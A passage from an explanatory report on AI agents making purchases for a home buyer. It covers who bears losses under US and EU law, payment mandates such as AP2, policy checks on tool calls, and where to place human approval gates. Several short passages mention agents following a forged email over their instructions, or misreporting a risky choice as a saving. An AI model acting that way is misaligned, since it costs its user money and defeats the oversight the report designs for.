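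American Express may be an exception. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. Kiplinger gives no conditions for this protection, which might cover only certain agents or retail goods, or require proof of the original instruction. A single line in a consumer magazine is too little to rely on for a $9,000 payment, so the buyer would need the issuer's written terms.

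AI companies promise very little. OpenAI's US terms of use from December 2024 offered the service "as is" and limited the company's total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under that clause, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, about 0.5% of a $45,000 deposit. Such terms change often, and some consumer laws override them.

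### Claims against the agent's provider

The user could still try to recover her loss from the company that provides the agent, or from the model's developer if that is a different company. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which lists agency law, negligence and product liability, contracts, and new legislation as the likely routes to liability. Each of these routes has a serious weakness when the loss comes from a bad purchase.

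The most direct claim is for breach of contract, such as when the provider promised that the agent would never spend above a set limit and the agent did. Most disputes will be less clear. The payment-law commentary on Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all the user's stated preferences but leaves an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never specified a longer connection because nobody would think to. A court would have to decide what the instruction implied, and even if the user won, the liability cap could leave them with almost nothing.

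Consumer protection law can sometimes let a buyer recover more than the cap. Most US states let consumers sue over misleading business practices, and some allow extra damages. If the provider advertised that its agent "always finds the best price" while knowing that the agent favoured certain sellers, the buyer might have a good case. Her case would be much weaker if the advertising was accurate and the agent simply made a mistake.

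In a negligence claim, she would argue that the provider failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by letting an untested agent make payments. A product liability claim usually focuses on a defect in the product, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning. PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general has used this kind of argument against OpenAI.

The main obstacle to both claims is the *economic loss rule*. US courts generally refuse to award damages in negligence or product liability when someone has lost only money, without any injury or damage to other property. The rule usually blocks a claim that the agent paid $20,000 too much for the house, though it doesn't block one for a fire started by a wrong electrical part the agent ordered. Some states make exceptions, for example for careless professional advice, but it's uncertain whether an AI agent's advice would qualify.

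Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. But the law gives the buyer no new right to compensation, and a provider can still argue that its mistake didn't cause her loss or that she was careless too.

### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can't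 use its terms of service to exclude liability.

The directive doesn't cover a house buyer's most likely losses. It provides compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Its preamble gives "pure economic loss" as an example of harm that doesn't by itself create liability. So if an agent overpays for a house, picks a bad builder or sends the deposit to the wrong account, the directive gives the buyer no claim. She might have one if a defect in the agent deleted her family photographs, or if the agent wrongly switched off the heating and the pipes burst.

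The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, could have helped buyers more. It would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims under national law, including claims for financial loss where that law allows them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Buyers in the EU therefore have to rely on contract law, consumer law and each country's negligence rules, which differ a good deal on financial loss.

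### What the user gives up without a professional

The human professionals in a property deal are expensive partly because they are accountable for their mistakes. A lawyer, broker, surveyor or architect generally has to work with the skill of a reasonably competent member of the profession. If a professional falls short of that standard and a client loses money as a result, the client can sue, often for purely financial losses, and an insurer may pay. A licensing board can also suspend or expel the professional.

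Suppose a neighbour has a right to drive across the buyer's garden, which lowers the house's value by $60,000. If her lawyer carelessly missed this right in the records, she could claim up to $60,000 from the lawyer, but if her AI agent missed it and the provider's terms were like OpenAI's in 2024, she might get $240 from the provider.

The difference is smaller in practice. Professionals promise to take care, not to succeed, so the buyer would have to prove that a competent lawyer would have found the problem, which can require a paid expert. Most US states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, whereas solicitors in England must have at least £2 million of cover. Home inspectors in many states limit their liability by contract to the fee, perhaps $500, and an architect's insurance may have lapsed by the time a crack appears. The buyer should ask for proof of insurance and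 whether there is a limit on how much she could claim.

Each profession covers a different risk, so replacing one of them with an AI agent leaves a particular gap:

| Professional | Typical mistake | What the client has besides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Fails to pass on a known defect | A duty of loyalty in many states, and a licence the broker could lose |
| Lawyer | Misses a claim on the title or a deadline | A malpractice claim, and in most states a fund for theft by lawyers |
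| Surveyor | Overlooks visible damp or a failing roof | A claim for the missed defect, often with a low limit |
| Architect | Draws a beam that can't carry the load | A claim for the cost of putting it right |

A professional who uses an AI agent generally remains responsible for the result. A buyer can therefore keep much of the saving and most of the protection by having an AI agent collect the documents and draft questions, and paying a lawyer to review the contract. The written engagement has to include the review, because a lawyer hired only to attend the closing may not be liable to the buyer for a harmful clause in the contract. Some insurers have begun to exclude claims connected with AI, so the buyer has reason to ask whether the lawyer's policy does.

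### Who should bear the loss?

The case for making users pay is that they choose the agent, write its instructions, set its spending limit and benefit from the time it saves. If they could return every purchase they regretted, sellers would have to raise prices for everyone else. Making users pay also encourages them to monitor the agent, though a person who has to check every step gets little benefit from delegating.

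Merchants can often limit the damage at the lowest cost. A shop can resell a returned saw, and its website can ask an agent to confirm an unusual order. But the shop can't see what the user asked the agent to buy. The payment-law commentary on Mondaq points out that large merchants can shift the risk to agent platforms by contract, while smaller ones often lack the bargaining power. The argument for making the merchant bear the loss mostly doesn't apply to building work, because a builder who has followed an apparently valid order can't recover concrete that has already been poured.

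Providers are best placed to prevent mistakes because they can test the agent and fix an error for all customers at once. They can also spread the remaining losses across everyone who uses it. If the agent's error loses a $45,000 deposit in one purchase out of 500, the average loss is $90 per purchase, which a provider could add to its price or spend on prevention. For the buyer who loses the deposit, $45,000 may be all her savings. A provider whose liability is capped at $240 has much less financial reason to spend that $90, although bad publicity would hurt it too.

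Providers would answer that full liability could make agents overly cautious or expensive, and that users might write careless instructions if somebody else paid for the consequences. Both concerns are reasonable, but bank customers already share losses in a similar way. They bear the first $50 of many thefts, and more if they report them late, so they have a reason to be careful without risking ruin.

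A sensible division would follow the cause of the loss. Banks and providers would bear losses from takeovers, because they control most of the security. The provider would also bear losses above some modest amount when the agent broke a clear written instruction, such as a spending limit or an approved account number. The user would bear the cost of choices that followed her instructions but turned out badly, as she does when she shops for herself. Disputes over vague instructions would remain, and would depend heavily on what each side could prove from its records. No US payment rule currently divides losses this way, so a buyer who wants this protection needs it in the provider's contract before she gives the agent access to her money.

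## How can a person supervise an AI agent without redoing its work?

The hypothetical buyer will bear the losses from many of her AI agent's mistakes, so she needs to catch the expensive ones before they take effect. If she repeated all of the agent's work, she would gain nothing by delegating it. Instead, she can limit what the agent can do and closely check a few facts before the most important steps.

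### What each safeguard stops

A person can set up several safeguards with little more than a bank's app. Kiplinger recommends giving an agent read-only access or a separate account with a limited balance, turning on instant alerts, and revoking the agent's access quickly if something goes wrong. The advice comes from the head of Nametag, which sells identity checks, but none of these steps requires its products.

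| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Payments and signatures by the agent | A misread document, or private details passed on |
| Separate account holding $500 | Losses above $500 from that account | Bad purchases under $500, and promises made by email |
| Spending limit | A payment or weekly total that is too large | A poor choice within the limit |
| Approval gate | A step the buyer would refuse | An error she overlooks, or a step the agent never takes |
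| Waiting period | A hasty or forged request that someone spots in time | An error nobody looks for |
| Escrow | Payment to the builder before the agreed work is done | Bad work that passes the agreed test |
| Independent check | A mistake in the agent's source or reasoning | A mistake that the second source shares |
| Log | Nothing directly, but it helps her find errors | Anything the program didn't record |
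| Revocation | Further actions by the agent | Whatever the agent has already signed or paid |

These safeguards can fail if a small setting is wrong. A limit of $1,000 per payment won't stop nine payments of $1,000, so the buyer also needs a weekly limit. The $500 account protects her only if she turns off overdrafts and automatic top-ups.

None of the limits on money would have stopped the email that approved $4,000 of deeper foundations. To prevent that, she could let the agent draft messages to the builder but not send them, or have the program hold any message that mentions a price.

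To revoke an agent's authority, the buyer has to end its access to her bank, email and e-signature accounts and cancel any payments it has scheduled. Mondaq's commentary on payment law advises providers to make a withdrawal of authority take effect before the next transaction. The buyer should also tell the builder in writing that the agent no longer acts for her, because a builder who doesn't know this may reasonably keep relying on the agent's messages.

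### Checking a tool call outside the model

A program between the model and its tools can enforce some of these limits. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a free program of this kind. The model can only propose a tool call. Before the call runs, Agentao checks it against a written policy and returns *allow*, *deny*, or *prompt*, which means asking a person.

Each rule can test the tool's name, the details of the request and the current state of the job. The buyer's policy might include these:

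| Tool | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a document | Always | Deny |
| Pay | The account isn't on the buyer's confirmed list | Deny |
| Pay | More than $200 | Prompt |
| Pay | $200 or less | Allow |

Suppose the agent proposes to pay the builder $9,000, using an account number that the buyer has confirmed. Agentao works through the policy in a fixed order:

1. It denies anything on a built-in list of unsafe actions.
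2. If the agent is in read-only mode, it denies any call that would change something.
3. It applies the prohibitions for this particular job, which would include the two "deny" rules above.
4. It applies the other rules set by the user or the company running the program, and the first match decides. The $9,000 payment matches "more than $200", so the answer is "prompt".
5. If nothing has matched, it applies the general rules for the agent's current mode.
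6. If there is still no match, it uses the tool's own setting, which either requires confirmation or lets the call run.

The job's prohibitions come before the permissions, so a broad rule such as "allow payments to builders" can't override a specific ban. If the buyer refuses the payment, the model gets an instruction not to try the same thing another way. The program records each decision before the action starts and the outcome when it ends.

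The policy check protects the buyer better than writing "never pay a new account" in the agent's instructions. The agent might follow a forged email instead of that instruction, or the program might drop the instruction when condensing old messages. The check only compares an account number with a list, so neither problem can change its result. Jin and colleagues don't treat instructions in ordinary language as a dependable security boundary.

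The check still depends on the information the program receives. If the agent pays through the bank's website, the tool call may contain only "click at this point on the screen", and no rule about payments will match it. The buyer should therefore keep the agent out of her online banking and give it a payment tool with separate fields for the amount and the recipient. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their program relies on accurate descriptions of each tool, so a payment tool that someone has wrongly labelled as needing no confirmation could get through at step 6.

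A badly written rule can also leave the decision to the model. In one of the paper's examples, the policy lets a customer support agent send a reply if the model reports a confidence of at least 0.9. Agents are often poor at telling which of their tasks will fail, so this rule would let the agent send a wrong reply whenever the model was confident in it. A rule for the builder's payment should instead depend on a record that the model can't edit, such as the inspector's signed report.

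Jin and colleagues illustrate Agentao with three cases, none of which involves a purchase: the support requests, an analysis of local data, and a daily summary that runs with nobody present. They didn't measure how accurately the program enforces its rules, how much it slows an agent down, or whether agents complete fewer tasks under it, and they don't prove that it is safe. The case for an outside check therefore rests on how such a check works rather than on measured results.

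### A budget is not consent to every choice

In an example from PYMNTS, someone asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. Without exceeding that budget, the agent can choose the airline, accept a non-refundable fare, add insurance and split the trip across several charges, even though the person hasn't approved any of those choices.

A budget of at most $90,000 for the extension leaves the agent even more to decide. Suppose one builder quotes $88,000, with a two-year warranty and payment after each stage. Another quotes $84,000 but wants half the money before starting and offers no warranty. Both quotes are within budget, but the buyer could lose $42,000 if the second builder disappears. An agent that knew only her maximum might choose the cheaper quote and report a saving of $4,000.

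She could add rules, such as paying no more than 10 percent upfront and hiring only insured builders. Mondaq's commentary suggests that providers specify the type of purchase, the amount, the sellers, the timing and how much discretion the agent has over anything the user left out. That discretion matters most, because nobody can list every bad term in advance. A safe default is for the agent to ask her about any important term that her instructions don't mention.

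### A digital mandate, step by step

A mandate is a record of what an AI agent may do for its user, how much it may spend and when its permission ends. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two linked mandates, a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay.

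Both mandates start *open*, as a set of limits, and become *closed* when they refer to one particular purchase. If the buyer wants a wet tile saw for at most $300 and won't be there when the agent orders it, the process runs like this:

1. **The agent drafts the limits.** The open checkout mandate lists two acceptable saws and two shops. The open payment mandate sets the $300 maximum and names her credit card.
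2. **The buyer signs.** A *trusted surface*, which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows her the limits. She approves them with a fingerprint, for example, and the software adds a digital signature. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows. One of AP2's published examples lasts an hour.
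3. **The shop makes an offer.** The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of it: one wet saw at $279, with its delivery and returns terms.
4. **The agent commits.** It signs closed mandates that contain a *hash* of the shop's record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code.
5. **The card side checks the payment.** The company that holds her card details compares the payment mandate with her limits. If they match, it issues a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purpose.
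6. **The shop checks the purchase.** It confirms that the hash matches its own record, that she allowed this shop and that the saw is on her list. If a check fails, it returns an error. It can also ask her to come back and approve the purchase herself.
7. **Everyone keeps a record.** The shop and its payment processor issue signed receipts, which refer to the closed mandates by their hashes.

AP2 requires ordinary code to perform the checks, even when a company uses a language model for its other dealings with the agent. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show what the buyer approved and what each company saw.

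However, the agent writes the mandate that the buyer signs. If the agent lists the product number of a dry saw and she doesn't notice, the purchase passes every check, because the saw is an approved item and costs less than $300. If she later disputes the purchase, the signed mandate is strong evidence against her. She should compare the product number with the manufacturer's own page before signing, which takes a minute.

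The signature may not be the user's. In one variant described in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user approves. If she later claims she never agreed, part of the evidence comes from a company she may be in dispute with.

The design does protect some of her privacy. The agent should show each company only the limits it needs to check. The $300 maximum is in the payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the card payment, so the shop doesn't have to learn how much more she would have paid unless it also processes its own payments.

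AP2 is much better suited to buying a tile saw than a house. Its specification defines limits on shops and items, and developers can add others if they also supply a way to check them. A program could use an official map to check whether a house is outside any flood zone, but it couldn't check whether the kitchen feels light. AP2's first version also focuses on payments such as cards, with bank transfers planned for later, but buyers usually send house deposits by wire or cheque.

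### What Visa requires

Visa added rules for agent payments in April 2026. The law firm FBT Gibbons writes in *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* that the rules require identity verification under Visa's specifications and a token in place of the card number. According to Mondaq's commentary, the agent's provider must also register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match that instruction and keep records.

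Visa said in July that banks in its test programme approve agent payments with passkeys, digital keys that a person unlocks on their own device, often with a fingerprint. It says this ties each payment to a verified user and an explicit instruction. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reports that Visa has also built a system that compares a proposed purchase with the user's plain-language request. That could catch an agent buying a sofa instead of a saw, but a request for "a good saw for tiles" would match both a wet saw and a dry one.

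A separate Visa system lets shops recognise agents that Visa has approved. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* presents it as a way to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots, but an approved agent can still choose the wrong product.

The buyer should save the mandate, the receipt and the seller's terms with her building contract rather than rely on companies to keep them. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a company newsletter, lists a Visa requirement to keep order confirmations for 120 days. If companies kept them no longer than that, the record of an October payment could be gone by the end of February, possibly before a crack appears in the new wall. According to the newsletter, Visa's rules also make cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

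### Recording the seller's terms

A mandate can show what the buyer allowed, but a dispute may depend on the seller's promises. The Legal Context Protocol, launched in June 2026, gives agents a standard place to find a seller's terms. The company Integra Ledger and the American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, manage the protocol.

The basic requirement of Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* is only that a seller publish a file at a fixed address on its website, with a link to a downloadable copy of the seller's terms. For a builder, that copy could be a PDF.

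The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a fuller version. Before committing, the agent downloads the terms for this particular deal, calculates their hash and compares it with the hash the seller quoted. The payment record then includes the hash, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the builder later produces a contract with a one-year warranty instead of the agreed two years, the buyer can hash both copies and show which one matches the record.

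The hash is optional, though, so a seller can follow the standard without giving her this proof. Even with the hash, she learns only which document applied, not whether the agent understood the terms, whether they were fair or whether a court would enforce them. Blycha and colleagues argue more broadly that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority.

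Accounts also differ on whether the Legal Context Protocol can stop a bad purchase. PYMNTS reports that it halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, but the American Arbitration Association says that it does not slow or block a deal. The association helps run the protocol, so its description is safer to follow. The buyer's own program, her bank or another service therefore has to hold purchases for approval. The protocol's *Level 4* does list escrow and conditional payments among the optional services that a seller's file can point to.

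### When a review is worth $20

A review costs time, so the buyer needs a way to decide which steps deserve one. Let *p* be the chance of an error, *q* the share of errors that a review catches, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of the review. On average, the review saves more than it costs if

p × q × L > c

Suppose a review takes a supervisor half an hour, which she values at $20. If the agent's work has a 2 percent chance of containing an error and she catches 70 percent of errors, the review is worth doing when an error would cost more than $20 ÷ (0.02 × 0.70), or about $1,430.

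| Step | Possible loss | Average saving from a $20 review |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the tile saw | $300 | $4.20 |
| Paying the builder for a stage | $9,000 | $126 |
| Sending the house deposit | $45,000 | $630 |

She should therefore review the $9,000 stage payment and leave the saw to the agent. The calculation should use the amount she could lose, which may be less than the amount she pays. If she would probably recover two thirds of a mistaken payment from the builder, she could lose $3,000, and the review is still worthwhile because it saves $42 on average.

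The percentages are assumptions, but she can test how much they matter. With a 70 percent catch rate, reviewing the $9,000 payment is worthwhile if the chance of error is at least about 0.3 percent. With a 2 percent chance of error, it is worthwhile if she catches at least 11 percent of errors. The calculation uses the average loss, which doesn't reflect the harm a single large loss could do. She would have good reason to review the $45,000 deposit even at a much lower chance of error, because losing it once could end the purchase.

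### Do people notice errors when they approve?

Research on older kinds of automation suggests that a 70 percent catch rate may be optimistic. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), volunteers did a simulated flying task, some with a computer that pointed out events needing a response and was usually right. When the computer missed an event, the volunteers using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When it recommended something wrong, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, although accurate instruments showed the mistake. The volunteers weren't pilots, which makes them more comparable to a buyer who isn't a professional.

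People can rely on an AI too much (*overreliance*), and a better system can make this worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), 181 recruiters assessed job applications with help from AI. Those given a more accurate AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those given a weaker one. Similarly, a supervisor who has seen an agent handle twenty invoices correctly may barely check the twenty-first.

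*Approval fatigue* comes from the number of requests. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the warnings. Many were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct. But a person who dismisses dozens of irrelevant warnings may easily dismiss an important one too.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users let its coding agent act without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. The figures don't show how many errors either group caught, and mistakes in code are usually easier to undo than a payment to a builder.

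None of these studies tested a person approving an agent's property purchases, so the buyer's catch rate is uncertain. It probably depends a great deal on what the approval screen shows her. A message that reads "Foundations finished, pay $9,000?" invites her to press yes. A better screen would show:

- the amount due under the signed contract, next to the amount requested;
- the inspector's report, taken directly from the inspector;
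- the account number the buyer confirmed by phone, next to the one on the request;
- any earlier payment for the same stage.

Code should fetch these facts from the original records, because an agent that has misread the contract will repeat the mistake in its summary. The buyer can then make four comparisons in a few minutes without redoing the agent's work.

A provider could also measure how well its users check an agent's requests. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether staff notice them. An agent's program could occasionally show the buyer a fake payment request that cannot move money, then tell her whether she caught it. If she approves most of the fake requests, she needs fewer requests to review, a clearer screen or another person to check them.

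### Where to put the gates

One objection to approval gates is that they take away the benefit of delegation. Mondaq's commentary acknowledges that asking users to review the terms before every purchase would reduce risk more but make the product less attractive. If the house and extension took 300 tool calls and each needed a $20 review, the buyer would spend $6,000 and 150 hours. She would also get tired and might catch fewer errors. If she caught only 20 percent of errors instead of 70 percent, a review would be worthwhile only for losses above $5,000.

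She can avoid most of this by placing gates only before acts she can't undo, such as signing an offer or paying for a stage of work. The two jobs might have about 20 of these gates, which at $20 and half an hour each would come to $400 and ten hours. In Srivastava's construction finance tests, the agent similarly prepares a payment and leaves it for a person to approve.

The hard part is recognising which acts can't be undone. Emailing the seller her maximum price involves no payment, but she can't take the information back. Concrete hides the foundations within hours, so the agent should get her approval before the builder pours it, even if no payment is due that day. Mondaq's commentary suggests a pause for unusual sellers, unusual amounts and new ways of paying. New ways of paying are easy to overlook, but FBT Gibbons points out that, unlike card payments, payments in stablecoins (digital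 tokens that usually track the dollar) come with no right to reverse the charge.

A person who checks an agent's work only before irreversible acts can also miss earlier mistakes. If the agent wrongly rejected the best house in May, the buyer may approve an offer in June that is correct in every detail but is for a worse house. She can look for such mistakes by checking a small random sample of the work she doesn't otherwise review, such as five rejected listings a week.

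With these limits in mind, the powers for the two jobs could look like this:

| Part of the job | The agent alone | The agent, after the buyer approves | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Reads listings, checks flood maps, asks factual questions | Shares her income or savings | Views the house |
| Offer | Compares recent sales and drafts the offer | Discusses a price, stating that it isn't binding | Signs the offer or gives up a condition |
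| Survey and title | Asks for dates and prices | Books and pays from the $500 account | Inspects the house; decides whether to withdraw |
| Mortgage | Compares loans and fills in forms | Sends documents to the lender | Confirms the facts and signs |
| Deposit and closing | Compares the figures with the contract | Asks for corrections | Confirms the account by phone, pays and signs |
| Builder | Requests and compares quotes | Tells builders which quote she prefers | Signs the contract |
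| Permit | Collects documents and watches deadlines | Submits the forms, if the office allows it | Signs as owner or architect |
| Stage payments | Prepares the payment and collects the evidence | Pays a confirmed account | Inspects the work |
| Extra work | Asks for the reason and a written price | Tells the builder that she refuses | Signs any change to the price |
| Defects | Records them and reminds the builder | Sends a formal complaint | Judges the repair and agrees any settlement |

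The buyer could move some items to the left as the agent proves reliable. After it has booked ten viewings without trouble, she might let it pay small fees on its own. She should be slower to loosen the rule for stage payments, because there will be only a handful of them and she can learn little from ten good viewings about how the agent handles invoices.

The buyer also has to decide what the agent should do when she doesn't answer. It should wait for her approval before making a payment, but waiting is dangerous when a deadline is close. If the lender withdraws and she is in hospital on May 8, an agent that does nothing without her approval will let the deadline pass, and she may lose her deposit. She could sign a cancellation notice in advance and leave it with her lawyer, with written instructions to deliver it that afternoon if the loan is still missing and nobody can reach her.
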